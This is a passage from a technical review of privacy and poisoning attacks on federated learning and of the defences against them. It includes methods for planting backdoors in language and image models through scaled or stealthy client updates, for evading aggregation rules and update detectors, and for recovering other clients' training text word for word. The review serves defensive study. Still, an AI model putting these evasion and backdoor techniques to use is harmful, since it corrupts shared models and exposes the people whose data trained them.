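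Wang and Li also built a detector that runs on the client before each round. It takes five training steps on 128 local examples and records the mean, spread and largest value of the weights in the layers that attackers usually target. If any of these differs too much from its values in earlier rounds, the client skips the round. The check took less than 0.9 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. When a server had tampered with the last layer, the score for some biases reached about 10¹¹, while scores for an untampered model stayed below 4,000 throughout training.

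That range for honest models is wide, so an attacker who knows the detector has some room to stay below the alarm threshold. The broader argument comes from a review of known attacks, which does not prove that a new attack must be visible.

### Withholding entries with too few contributors

Many of the attacks above work because only one client contributes to a particular entry of the sum. Suimon and colleagues' own defence, per-element secure aggregation, reveals an entry only if at least t clients sent a nonzero value for it. It doesn't require clients to inspect the model.

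Each client adds an extra mask to its nonzero entries and reports which entries are nonzero. The decryptors, the small group of helpers from Flamingo, count the contributors to each entry and release the extra masks only where the count reaches a threshold. If the server lies about the contributors, the masks it receives don't match those in the sum, and it gets noise. Colluding clients could claim contributions they never made, so the decryptors raise the threshold by the largest number of colluders they expect.

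This withholds what Pasquini and colleagues' first attack, LOKI and the planted adapter need, if it covers the layers they use. It doesn't fully stop the attack that uses Fowl and colleagues' original layer, although Suimon and colleagues list that attack among those it could prevent. In the table with three clients, if t is 2, the server loses the last row, which has one contributor, but still receives the first two. Their difference is the first client's image, as before, unless the client has rounded these entries to zero.

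With 256 clients and updates of five million entries, protecting a tenth of the entries added 1.6 seconds of computation for a user who served as both client and decryptor, and about 6 seconds for the server. Protecting 40% increased the user's computation time up to 6.4-fold.

The method works with sparse updates, in which clients set small values to zero. In a test on handwritten digits with about 95% of the entries at zero, accuracy fell by at most about one point when clients had similar data. When each client held only two of the ten digits and t was 20 or 30, accuracy fell by up to five points. Such clients tend to change different parameters, so more entries miss the threshold and the model can't learn from those entries.

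Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that their method lets the server and the decryptors see which entries each client changed. Pasquini and colleagues' stealthier attack needs only that information, because it just checks whether an entry is zero. Ordinary secure aggregation hides which entries each client changed. If clients applied Suimon and colleagues' method to the first layer of a language model, where each word has its own row, the changed entries could reveal which words each person had typed.

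### A curious server with many sums

A curious server can't choose the weights, but it can analyse the sums it receives. Each neuron in a fully connected layer picks up a different mixture of the same inputs, and one approach uses statistical methods to separate those inputs. According to Zhao and colleagues, this works for at most 1,024 images in a sum, and only if clients take a single training step. Diana and colleagues add that the recovered images are very noisy when the sum contains more than 200.

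Another approach compares rounds with different participants. Suppose the server sees a sum of 11 from clients 1 and 2, 13 from clients 1 and 3, and 16 from clients 2 and 3. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives twice client 1's value, so client 1 sent 4. Lam and colleagues developed this into an attack on real gradients, which Pasquini and colleagues describe as effective only in a restricted setting. The server has to know who took part in each round, and clients have to use the same local data every time. The server also has to keep sending the same model, so it no longer fits the honest-but-curious threat model.

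Under these conditions, the attack can separate many clients and tolerate some noise. It doesn't apply to large deployments where a phone probably takes part only once. A federation of hospitals is more exposed because the same few clients return and the server can identify them. Zhao and colleagues note that selecting clients suitably prevents such attacks. For instance, if clients 1 and 2 always take part together, the server can work out only their total, however many rounds they join.

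### A curious client that subtracts its own share

Clients also see the aggregate, regardless of what masking or encryption hides from the server. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* that a client can recover other clients' sentences word for word while following the protocol.

The client compares the models before and after a round and divides the difference by the learning rate to get the average gradient G. With c clients in the round and a gradient g of its own, the average gradient of the others is

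R = (c · G − g) / (c − 1)

If four clients have an average of 5 for some parameter and the attacker sent 2, the others average (20 − 2) / 3 = 6. The attacker then proceeds in four steps:

1. It lists the tokens (words or parts of words) that the others used. In models with separate tables for reading and writing words, only the tokens that appeared in the input have nonzero rows in the reading table's gradient.
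2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens one at a time. It prefers continuations that match the gradient of the writing table and that the language model finds likely.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether R contains it. At least three different tokens must match at about the same scale, one of them near the end of the sentence.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from R and starts again, since the rest is now easier to read.

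In the most detailed test, the four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 film-review sentences. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, or 78%, with no false sentences. The best result was 80.2%, in tests where the sum covered up to four times as many tokens as the number of values the model uses to represent each token. Earlier attacks break down when the two numbers are about equal. The attack also recovered names, addresses and telephone numbers from company emails.

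Three earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any of the tests, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. They were designed for a server that sees single updates, and one can't recover the last token of a sentence, so it could never produce an exact match. The new attack also did better in almost all settings on measures that credit partial matches.

Recovery declines as the sum grows. It was just over 40% with 512 sentences and approached zero in the largest tests, which went up to 65,536 tokens. Longer sentences are also harder to recover. In a test on 32 emails, the attack recovered all of them at up to 48 tokens each but far fewer at 96, where a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. The attack probably couldn't recover text from a round with thousands of phones, but it could from a round with a few hospitals or law firms using small batches.

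The full attack also needs a parallel-residual model, such as Pythia or GPT-J, in which two parts of each layer process the same input in parallel. On GPT-2, which lacks this design, a reduced version of the attack recovered 38 of 2,208 sentences and accepted 19 false ones. On the larger Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32.

The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences with or without clipping, because clipping multiplies a gradient by a single factor and the attack already estimates the scale of each sentence. The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, an update rule that in the first round keeps little more than the sign of each entry. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

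Gaussian noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level tested. The server can add this noise because the attacker here is a client. The result doesn't establish how little noise is enough, because the attack accepts a sentence only if its gradient matches within about half a percent, and even slight noise can make a correct sentence fail that check. An adaptive attacker could relax the check and accept more false sentences, or try to recover only fragments.

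## Experiments on corrupting the model

A malicious client can try to make the shared model useless for everyone, which is called an untargeted attack. It can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs but leaves it accurate on all others. Untargeted attacks are easier to notice because they lower accuracy. A defence can stop one kind of attack and fail against the other, so a test has to measure both the model's accuracy and how often the backdoor works.

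### Model replacement

Averaging dilutes a single client's update. If a client trains on green cars labelled as birds and sends an ordinary update, the honest updates cancel most of its effect, and later training soon removes what remains. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that the client can undo the dilution by multiplying its update by a suitable factor, a method they call model replacement.

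Suppose ten clients have equal weight, a parameter is 2.0, and the attacker wants it to be 2.3. Because the server averages the clients' changes, the attacker sends a change of 10 × 0.3 = 3.0. Late in training, honest changes are small and largely cancel out. If the other nine changes add up to 0.1, the average change is 3.1 / 10 = 0.31 and the parameter ends up at 2.31, close to the target. An attacker who doesn't know the right scaling factor can raise it a little each time and check whether the backdoor works.

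Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. A single attacker in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% immediately, without making the model less accurate on its main task. They also trained a word-prediction model on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, each acting as a client. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". By controlling eight clients, the attacker achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Poisoning only the training data took at least 400 clients for a similar effect. (The paper gives both 400 and 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000.)

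Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly because honest updates were still large and overwrote them, while those planted near the end lasted much longer. Backdoors triggered by rare phrases also lasted, because a client changes a word's parameters only if the word occurs in its own data.

### Clipping and noise against backdoors

Limiting the length of updates weakens model replacement. If the server clips every update to length M, one of ten equal clients can move the model by at most M/10 in a round, so the attacker must find a backdoored model within that distance of the current one.

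In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested an attacker who knows the limit on update length and trains within it. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The backdoor was meant to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s, while honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the same digits. With one attacker in every round (3.3% of clients), a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. Clipping rarely affected honest updates, because about 90% of them were shorter than 2 in most rounds.

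A clipping limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little Gaussian noise weakened the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise is less than a reasonable privacy guarantee would require. Clipping and noise can therefore stop attacks that differential privacy proofs do not cover.

The defences worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the tests with three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. Clipping updates to a length of 10 still left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70%. Adding weak noise reduced the accuracy of two of the three backdoors to 57% and 55%, but also lowered accuracy on the main task from 20% to 17%. Local noise with ε = 1.7 reduced backdoor accuracy somewhat further, to between 43% and 55%.

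Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested their attack against clipping and noise with 1,000 clients per round. It still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients, though only for some phrases. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop the attack made the model much worse at predicting words.

Clipping works if learning the backdoor takes a large update. The size needed varies with the phrase, so an attacker who can choose the phrase will choose one whose update fits under the clipping limit. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, making the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "palatable" took an update of length 89.5. Completing "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious" took only 26.7, because the trigger is rarer and the target word more common.

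Clipping works less well against later attacks that make smaller or more targeted changes to the model. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the parameters for rare words. The tightest clipping that did not harm the model barely reduced the final backdoor accuracy. Even with enough noise to interfere noticeably with the main task, backdoor accuracy stayed at about 75%. *FTA* (2023) describes an attack whose trigger adapts to each image, which requires a much smaller update. On three image datasets, clipping undermined older attacks but had less effect on FTA.

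### Small shifts and optimised attacks

The median and the trimmed mean discard extreme values, so they should cope well with an update that an attacker has multiplied by ten. Attackers responded by keeping their values within the range of honest updates. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced attacks that change many parameters slightly, and showed that these changes can either damage the model or plant a backdoor. The small changes add up across a large model, as explained in the section on theorems.

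*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats the choice of false updates as an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the server's rule for combining updates and looks for the false updates that move its result furthest from what it would have been without the attack. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) developed a general framework that also produces attacks for when the attacker doesn't know the rule. One of these, Min-Max, moves the false update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

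In a large model, a false update can be far from the average and still meet that condition. In the earlier example of updates with a million entries, a typical honest update is about 1,000 from the average, so any two are about 1,000 × √2 = 1,414 apart. A false update 1,000 from the average, in a direction unrelated to the honest deviations, is also about √(1,000² + 1,000²) = 1,414 from each honest one. All the attackers can send that same update.

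*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) tested these attacks on handwritten digits, shopping records and smartphone motion data, with 20% of clients malicious. The optimised attack in the table was designed against the median and trimmed mean. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients train on images or records with a trigger and then amplify their updates.

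| Data and rule | Error, no attack | Error, optimised attack | Error, Min-Max | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain average | 5% | 32% | 90% | 70% |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 27% | 19% | 2% |
| Digits, median | 5% | 23% | 19% | 2% |
| Shopping, plain average | 17% | 60% | 34% | 41% |
| Shopping, trimmed mean | 21% | 47% | 40% | 2% |
| Shopping, median | 23% | 48% | 49% | 3% |
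| Motion, plain average | 5% | 38% | 14% | 91% |
| Motion, median | 7% | 16% | 17% | 2% |
| Motion, GAS with trimmed mean | 6% | 35% | 12% | 92% |

The median and trimmed mean stopped the amplified backdoor but did not prevent general damage to the model. On the shopping records, the Min-Max attack did more harm when updates were combined with the median than with a plain average.

GAS, which splits updates into parts to score clients and then averages the best-scoring updates, did not block the backdoor on the motion data. The model's error under that attack was only 7%, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have noticed little.

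### Adding copies of a central update

Fang and colleagues argue that the old rules are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. Their method, FoundationFL, takes the largest and smallest value of every parameter to form two extreme vectors. It then picks the client update furthest from its nearer extreme, adds copies of that update (by default, half as many as there are clients), and applies the median or trimmed mean to the enlarged set.

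The defence worked very well in tests. With the trimmed mean, error on the digits stayed at 5% under all seven main attacks. On the shopping records it was at most 22%, compared with 17% without an attack. The backdoor success rate never exceeded 3% on the digits, clothing images, shopping records or motion data.

However, an attacker who knows the method can try to get a false update copied. Suppose eight honest clients send 1 and two attackers send 50 and 100. The server adds five copies of 50, because 50 is 49 away from the nearest extreme and every other update is at an extreme. The trimmed mean, set to discard two values at each end, then averages six 1s and five 50s and returns 23.3, instead of the 1 it would have returned without the copies. The median still returns 1 in this example.

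Fang and colleagues' convergence proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the server makes the extra updates from its own clean data. The good results with the trimmed mean therefore apply to the attacks they tested and may not hold against one designed for the selection step. Clipping every update first would limit how far the attackers could spread the extremes.

### Attacking the blocks of a large model

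Strong aggregation rules filter updates along the direction in which they vary most, which should stop small shifts from adding up. But early versions filtered each block of 1,000 parameters separately to save computation. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents HIDRA, an attack that exploits this shortcut.

In each block, the attackers all send the same false values, placed as far from the honest average as the filter allows. If a share α of the updates lies at a distance z from the rest, it adds α(1 − α)z² to the variance and moves the average by αz. If the filter tolerates an extra variance of 1 and 20% of clients are malicious, z can be 2.5, which moves the block's average by 0.5. A model with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 blocks, so the total shift has a length of 0.5 × √1,700 ≈ 21.

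Choudhary and colleagues tested the HIDRA attack with 100 clients that held similar data, 20 of them malicious. Despite filtering, HIDRA cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 94% to 7%. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and by 62 on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks had little effect on the same defence. In these HIDRA tests, the attackers could see all the honest updates. When they knew only what their own clients would honestly have sent, accuracy on the three datasets fell by 86, 65 and 26 points respectively. Choudhary and colleagues did not test backdoors.

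Researchers expected the computation to be hard to reduce in general. The newer RandEigen processes the whole update at once, so it has no separate blocks for HIDRA to exploit.

### Backdoors that adapt to the server's rule

Krum, which selects a single update, can make a backdoor easier to plant. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that late in training, Krum tends to select an update close to the current model. An attacker can therefore submit a backdoored model close to the current one from every client they control. They don't need to multiply the update, because Krum doesn't average. In a test with 1,000 clients in one round, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high chance of having their model selected.

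CHAMP, an attack that McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, introduced, works without knowledge of the server's rule. The malicious client trains several small reference models, some with the backdoor and some without, and uses them to build a classifier that recognises signs of the backdoor. In each round it applies the classifier to the new shared model to estimate whether its last update got in. It then trains its next update to minimise

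L = L_backdoor + α · L_distance

where L_backdoor is the error on the poisoned data and L_distance measures how far the update strays from the current model. If recent updates seem to have been left out, α rises towards 1 and the client stays closer to the model. If they seem to be getting in, α falls towards 0 and the client concentrates on the backdoor.

McGaughey and colleagues used ten clients with similar data, one of them malicious in every round. The backdoor was a small white square in the corner of an image. The table compares CHAMP with ordinary data poisoning by the share of marked images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted:

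| Rule | Clothing, ordinary | Clothing, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Geometric median | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |

Across nine aggregation rules, CHAMP raised the attack's success rate by an average of 47 percentage points. Most of the increase came from Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best), Bulyan and two other rules that had largely stopped ordinary poisoning on at least one dataset. McGaughey and colleagues suggest that the median and trimmed mean are harder to probe because they combine each parameter separately, so the client gets no clear sign of whether its update was used. The model's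 accuracy on unmarked images usually changed little, though with Krum it fell from 88% to 82% on the clothing images.

The figures somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice. McGaughey and colleagues tried three distance measures and reported the best one for each rule, but a real attacker would have to guess which one to use. With one of the other measures, success against Krum on CIFAR-10 was only 2.5%.

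### Attackers who never communicate

Many of the attacks above assume that malicious clients share what they know and agree on a false update. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes that assumption. Each malicious client computes its honest update and then adds a push in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds, staying near the top of the normal range. Clients with similar data produce honest updates that point in roughly the same direction, which probably explains why the separate pushes reinforce one another.

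Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with older attacks on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. These are the losses of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, in percentage points:

| Rule or defence | Accuracy, no attack | A Little Is Enough | Optimised attack | Min-Max | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 87% | 39 | 72 | 22 | 77 |
| Median | 82% | 19 | 35 | 20 | 26 |
| Trimmed mean | 80% | 39 | 52 | 16 | 51 |
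| Multi-Krum | 82% | 22 | 13 | 21 | 22 |
| FLAME | 84% | 62 | not tested | 28 | 68 |
| FLTrust | 80% | 9 | not tested | 8 | 9 |

FLAME groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise. It did much worse than the simple median here, so clipping and noise did not prevent general damage even when combined with a filter. In FLTrust, the server compares each update with one it computes from its own clean data. FLTrust was the only defence that remained effective throughout, losing between 2 and 9 points under XFED across the six datasets.

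Mouri and colleagues write that XFED beats the older attacks in almost all cases, but in this table the optimised attack did more damage than XFED to the median and slightly more to the trimmed mean. PoisonedFL (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), an attack in which fake clients keep their updates consistent from one round to the next, also did more damage than XFED to the median. It took 38 points off the median but only 3 off Multi-Krum. The ranking of the rules therefore depends on which attack the tester chooses.

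Attackers can also send honest updates in some rounds, to earn the server's trust, and false ones in others (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *EnCAgg*). A rule that always discards the same number of updates then throws away honest ones when few or no clients attack, and may let false ones through when many attack together. Zhang and colleagues' defence requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest.

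A server could instead switch between defences. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that adaptively choosing among several defences kept the model robust against a substantial share of poisoned updates. The same paper introduces an attack called Trapsetter, which lowered accuracy by a further 8% to 10% compared with the best earlier attacks, and warns against assuming existing defences are secure.

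Enthoven and Al-Ars gave robust aggregation a plus against clients that alter their updates. In these tests, almost every rule failed against at least one attack, usually when 10% to 20% of clients were malicious, so a tilde fits the evidence better. Robust aggregation comes closest to a plus when the server has suitable clean data.

### Poisoning under masks and encryption

None of the defences that hide or shorten updates blocks poisoning. To save bandwidth, some systems have each client remove a random part of its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that a malicious client can skip this step, or remove only the values close to zero and keep those that carry the backdoor. Model replacement works just as well under secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption as without them.

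Hiding the updates also removes the evidence a filter needs. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists inspecting clients' updates as something a server can do only without secure aggregation. In the example with ten clients, the attacker's change of 3.0 would stand out if the server could see it. With masked updates, the server sees only the total of 3.1, which ten ordinary changes of 0.31 would also have produced. Even if the server later discovers the backdoor, it can't tell which client planted it.

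A server that can see the updates may still miss the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained backdoored models with an extra penalty for looking unusual to the server's detector, much as CHAMP later did with distance. The backdoored models evaded detectors that compared the direction of each submitted model with that of the shared one. Honest clients with unusual data make evasion easier, because learning from them requires the server to accept updates that differ considerably from the rest.

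## Do the attacks work under realistic conditions?

Many of the attacks described so far were tested under conditions that a real attacker might not have. Zhu and colleagues inverted untrained networks, and in many poisoning tests the attacker controlled 10% to 20% of the clients. Since 2021, several groups have rerun such attacks under more realistic conditions. They mostly found the attacks less dangerous, but each group tested only certain kinds of attacker.

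### Image reconstruction from modern networks

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether a curious server can reconstruct images from the updates of current vision networks. The server saw each client's update separately but didn't alter the model. Most other conditions favoured the attacker. Except in a preliminary test, each update came from one training step on one image. The server knew the label, and dropout was off.

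They strengthened the attack as well. Clients often send the server running averages of their batch normalization statistics, which the network updates after each batch:

new average = 0.9 · old average + 0.1 · batch value

Earlier attacks used the new average as it was. But the server sent the client the old average, so it can use both to solve for the batch value. If it sent 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch value was (2.3 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 5.0. In the preliminary test, on a ResNet-18 with batches of 16 images, this raised structural similarity from 0.030 to 0.054. Both scores are low, but Valadi and colleagues could make out some of the images' content.

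When an attack fails, either the gradient doesn't point to the image or the search got stuck. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues built a feasibility probe. It starts from random noise x₀ and moves in a straight line to the client's real image x*:

x(α) = (1 − α) · x₀ + α · x*

At regular points along the line, the probe measures how much a small step towards the real image improves the match between gradients, then tries ten random steps of the same length. The score ν is the share of cases in which a random step improves the match more than the step towards the image. A ν near 0 means the gradient guides the search in the right direction, while a ν near 1 means it gives the search no useful direction. The probe takes about 4,000 passes through the network, compared with some 10,000 iterations for one run of the attack, each of which takes more computation. Running the probe requires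 the real image, so it can be used to test a system but not to attack one.

The table gives results for three object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, and five image classifiers adapted to the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Batch normalization uses the statistics of the current batch in training mode and fixed values in inference mode.

| Network | Client's update | ν | Reconstruction |
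|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano (detector) | training mode | 0.97 | none |
| YOLOv8-nano (detector) | inference mode | 0.00 | faint structure |
| RetinaNet (detector) | training mode | 0.88 | none |
| RetinaNet (detector) | inference mode | 0.68 | none |
| DETR (detector) | same in both modes | 0.91 | none |
| Swin-T | training mode | 0.00 | accurate |
| SwinV2-T | training mode | 0.05 | accurate |
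| MaxViT-T | training mode | 0.76 | failed |
| ViT-B/16 | training mode | 0.09 | failed |
| ConvNeXt-T | training mode | 0.01 | failed |

Every attack failed where ν was high, and the attacks in the last two rows failed even though ν was low. For those two networks and MaxViT-T, the result was no better than the starting point, even when Valadi and colleagues started the search from a noisy copy of the real image.

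Valadi and colleagues then ran the five classifiers in their standard form on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and its reconstruction became noise when the batch contained two images. SwinV2-T, which had leaked everything at the smaller image size, leaked only traces of colour. They conclude that a curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned vision models by gradient matching, even at batch size one.

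The evidence for this comes from several networks but only one target image per setting. For ImageNet, Valadi and colleagues chose the image from five candidates because it was the easiest to reconstruct from Swin-T. Another image might have leaked more from another network. The probe also doesn't work at ImageNet resolution, where it gave ν = 0 for every model, including those that resisted. They warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolutions, which resemble the setups they found vulnerable.

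### Three kinds of inversion attack

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient matching with two other approaches. One uses a generative network to produce the images. In the other, a malicious server alters the model so that the server can calculate the inputs directly.

In tests, Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack did worse with larger batches, larger images, deeper networks and better-trained models. A single image was harder to recover with a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 with a ResNet-18. Repeated labels also made recovery harder, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. With four CIFAR-10 images in a batch, the signal-to-noise ratio of the recovered images was 22.0 decibels when the labels all differed and 14.0 when they were all the same.

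Ordinary federated averaging, in which clients take many local steps, gave further protection. When the server treated the whole update as one gradient, its reconstructions of the small CIFAR-100 images never exceeded 11.6 decibels. When it knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes and simulated the training, they reached 15.2 decibels at best.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the product of batch size and number of pixels. The experiments are better evidence that large batches and large images protect clients, because the error in the theorem is a total over all pixels of all images, which grows at this rate even when the error per pixel stays the same.

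Attacks that use a generative network can produce sharp images, but these may not show the client's data. When Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, one such attack still produced plausible images as long as it was given the label, so the images must have come from the label and the generator. A second attack worked only on networks with sigmoid activations, which few current models use, and a third needed training data similar to the client's.

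A malicious server did far better, recovering 61 of 64 ImageNet photographs from a single batch after adding Fowl and colleagues' layer, with 1,000 neurons, to the model. Guo and colleagues call such attacks impractical because clients can easily detect them. They cite Garov and colleagues' paper on SEER, but SEER is an attack that is hard to detect. Detection also protects clients only if they check the models they receive.

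### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, asked similar questions about untargeted poisoning. Earlier work assumed that attackers control 20% to 50% of clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, even 25% would be 250 million phones.

They consider much smaller shares realistic: at most 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only feeds false data to an unmodified app, and at most 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters the updates. They base these limits on surveys and discussions among experts, not on measurements. They argue that phones cost about $25 each, that the attacker must evade malware detection and keep up with changes to the app, and that anyone able to do this could make more money from bank fraud. Still, 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at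 that price, an amount some governments could afford.

The main test used handwritten characters from 34,000 simulated clients, 50 of whom took part in each of 500 rounds. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the clients has about three, and they take part in only two or three rounds. Clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss of accuracy to one percentage point or less when the attacker controlled a realistic share of clients, and in most settings when the share was 1%. Clipping takes far less computation than the other two, so Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether real systems need anything more elaborate. Capping how much data each client may contribute was also very effective against false data.

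They also call plain averaging highly robust, which is harder to accept. Their introduction reports that altered updates cut accuracy on the characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, but a later section puts the loss at about two points. They scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, so a model that an attacker ruined near the end could still score well. They acknowledge that the number of clients per round also matters. If attackers controlled 0.01% of clients and each round used 5,000 clients instead of 50, at least one attacker would be present in 39% of rounds, and a single large enough update can wreck a plain average. Clipping prevents this with almost no drawback, so the results support clipping much better than they support using no defence.

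For federations of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only false data from the organisations' own customers or patients, and found that it had no effect. They did not test altered updates, reasoning that a bank or hospital is bound by contract and maintains its software professionally. That is a judgement about motives and competence, and a federation whose members compete might judge differently.

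### Backdoors when the server picks clients at random

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite modern defences. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran six backdoor attacks with 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious. The server picked ten clients at random in each round. Clients had different data, computing power and connections, and attackers could not scale up their updates.

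Random selection matters because many earlier tests guaranteed the attacker a place in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four among the ten selected. They also object to attacks that compute a false update from honest clients' updates, which a real client doesn't see. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists A Little Is Enough and Min-Max among the attacks that use other clients' updates.

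Chen and colleagues averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of training to measure whether it lasts. Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under realistic conditions, the results depended on the data. Several backdoors still worked well on CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews and news articles. On hospital records, three attacks stayed weak at every share of malicious clients, while one that trains on rare examples remained effective. On shopping records, one attack did well at one particular share of malicious clients, but it made the model so inaccurate that an operator would have noticed.

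These results extend Shejwalkar and colleagues' work more than they overturn it. The shares of clients the attacker controls are at least ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attacks that use false data, and Chen and colleagues tested no defences. But in an app with a few thousand users rather than a billion installations, an attacker might well control 1% of the clients.

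### Attackers the failed attacks leave out

Valadi and colleagues exclude attackers with strong prior knowledge of what the images look like. They cite GradViT, an attack by Hatamizadeh and colleagues that guides its search with statistics from a separately trained image network. GradViT reconstructed photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from vision transformers, a type of network that includes ViT-B/16. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found vision transformers more vulnerable than older networks. Valadi and colleagues argue that a server may not have such knowledge of sensitive data. This is plausible for rare medical scans but less so for faces or street scenes, because there are large public collections of both.

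They also don't establish whether their results apply to data other than images, although a Swedish hospital project with tabular patient records partly motivated their work. There is good reason to doubt that the results do, since division in a fully connected layer can recover a single record, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered text from an aggregate.

Weaker inferences need much less information than image reconstruction. Reconstructing a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels means recovering 150,528 numbers, while membership inference needs only a yes or no on whether a record was in the training data. Neither Valadi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested membership inference. Guo and colleagues recommend larger batches, but in Li and colleagues' tests, larger batches made it easier to infer a property that everyone in the batch shared.

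### Overstated danger or unproven safety

On one reading of this evidence, the early demonstrations exaggerated the danger. Valadi and colleagues argue that successes under artificial conditions should not count as practical risk, because organisations may abandon useful projects over them. On the other reading, a failed attack guarantees nothing. Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the assumptions are set next to each other:

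| What differs | The attack works | The attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| The server's behaviour | It adds a layer and recovers 61 of 64 photographs | It follows the protocol, and gradient matching on large photographs does poorly |
| Prior knowledge | GradViT recovers images from vision transformers | Without a learned prior, ViT-B/16 yields noise |
| Image size | SwinV2-T leaks images of 32 × 32 pixels | SwinV2-T leaks only colour at 224 × 224 |
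| Share of malicious clients | At 20%, attacks do serious damage despite robust rules | At 0.1% or less, clipping keeps the loss to about a point |

Both columns can be true, depending on the deployment. An operator who trusts the server to follow the protocol and trains a large vision model on ordinary batches has little reason to give up much accuracy just to prevent image reconstruction. A hospital that doesn't trust the server can't rely on the right-hand column.

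Some disagreement remains even when the assumptions match. Valadi and colleagues take the failures as evidence that these gradients don't reveal the image in any form that gradient matching can extract. Yet their own work shows that an attack can easily fail for other reasons. The attack on YOLOv8-nano in inference mode produced a blank image until they switched to more precise arithmetic, because the differences it had to follow were only about 10⁻¹⁰. By making better use of the normalization statistics, they also extracted more from the same messages than earlier attacks had.

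This uncertainty matters more for privacy than for poisoning. A poisoning attack has to work during training, so an operator can reasonably plan for the attacks and attackers of the next few years. But a curious server can store today's updates and try again whenever someone publishes a better attack.

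## What deployed systems and regulators' cases show

### Google's keyboard models

Gboard is the best-documented federated system in everyday use. Its main defence has been client-level differential privacy, with Google's server adding the noise. Xu and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that they had trained and deployed more than twenty language models this way. They gave the strength of each guarantee as ρ, a measure of privacy loss over the whole training run, which converts to ε by

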